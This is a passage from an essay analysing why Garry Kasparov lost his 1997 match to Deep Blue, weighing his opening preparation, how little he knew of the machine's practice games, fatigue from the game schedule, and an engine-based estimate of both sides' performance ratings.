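His strategy was the most important of these within his control. He followed the conventional advice to avoid early fights, play slowly and wait for the machine to make a mistake. That suited the programs he had practised against, but it kept him out of the sharp, well-prepared positions in which he was the best player in the world. Schaeffer and Plaat noticed that both his losses came in openings favoured by his old rival Anatoly Karpov, which Kasparov had studied mainly from the white side. He told Doggers, with some irony, that he lost only when he played a "normal" opening, so the strange openings don't fully explain his defeat. Still, he regretted his preparation as a whole and called it very poor.

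Kasparov also had almost nothing to study, because IBM had not shared Deep Blue's practice games. A human challenger would have had hundreds of published games. Kasparov had to guess how much the machine had improved, and he guessed too low. This probably made the shock of game two worse. If he had already seen Deep Blue make a few quiet positional moves like 37.Be4, he might have taken that one more calmly.

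Another possible factor was the schedule, which put the games in pairs on consecutive days. Game five was long and tense, and Kasparov had to play again the next day, while Deep Blue did not get tired. He believes game six would have gone differently after a day off. Fatigue is at least as plausible an explanation for that game as the bug, and it involves fewer steps.

Finally, Deep Blue was much stronger than the year before. JBNielsen tried to measure this in 2012, in *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches*, by running all twelve games from the two matches through the engine Rybka 4 at 30 seconds a move. He added up how much each side's moves lost compared with the engine's preferred moves and converted the average error into a rating.

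| Match | Kasparov | Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2661 | 2713 |
| 1997 | 2658 | 2837 |

On these figures Kasparov played about as well in 1997 as he had when he won, and the machine improved by 124 points. If the rook move had wrecked his play, one would expect his rating to fall. JBNielsen warns readers not to take the experiment too seriously, with good reason. Thirty seconds is not long, quiet openings offer fewer chances to go wrong, and a six-game average could hide a decline after game one. The 1997 figure also leaves out the resignation in game two, because resigning is not a move. When JBNielsen added an imaginary blunder to represent the resignation, Kasparov's rating for that game dropped to 1026, about the level of a weak club player.
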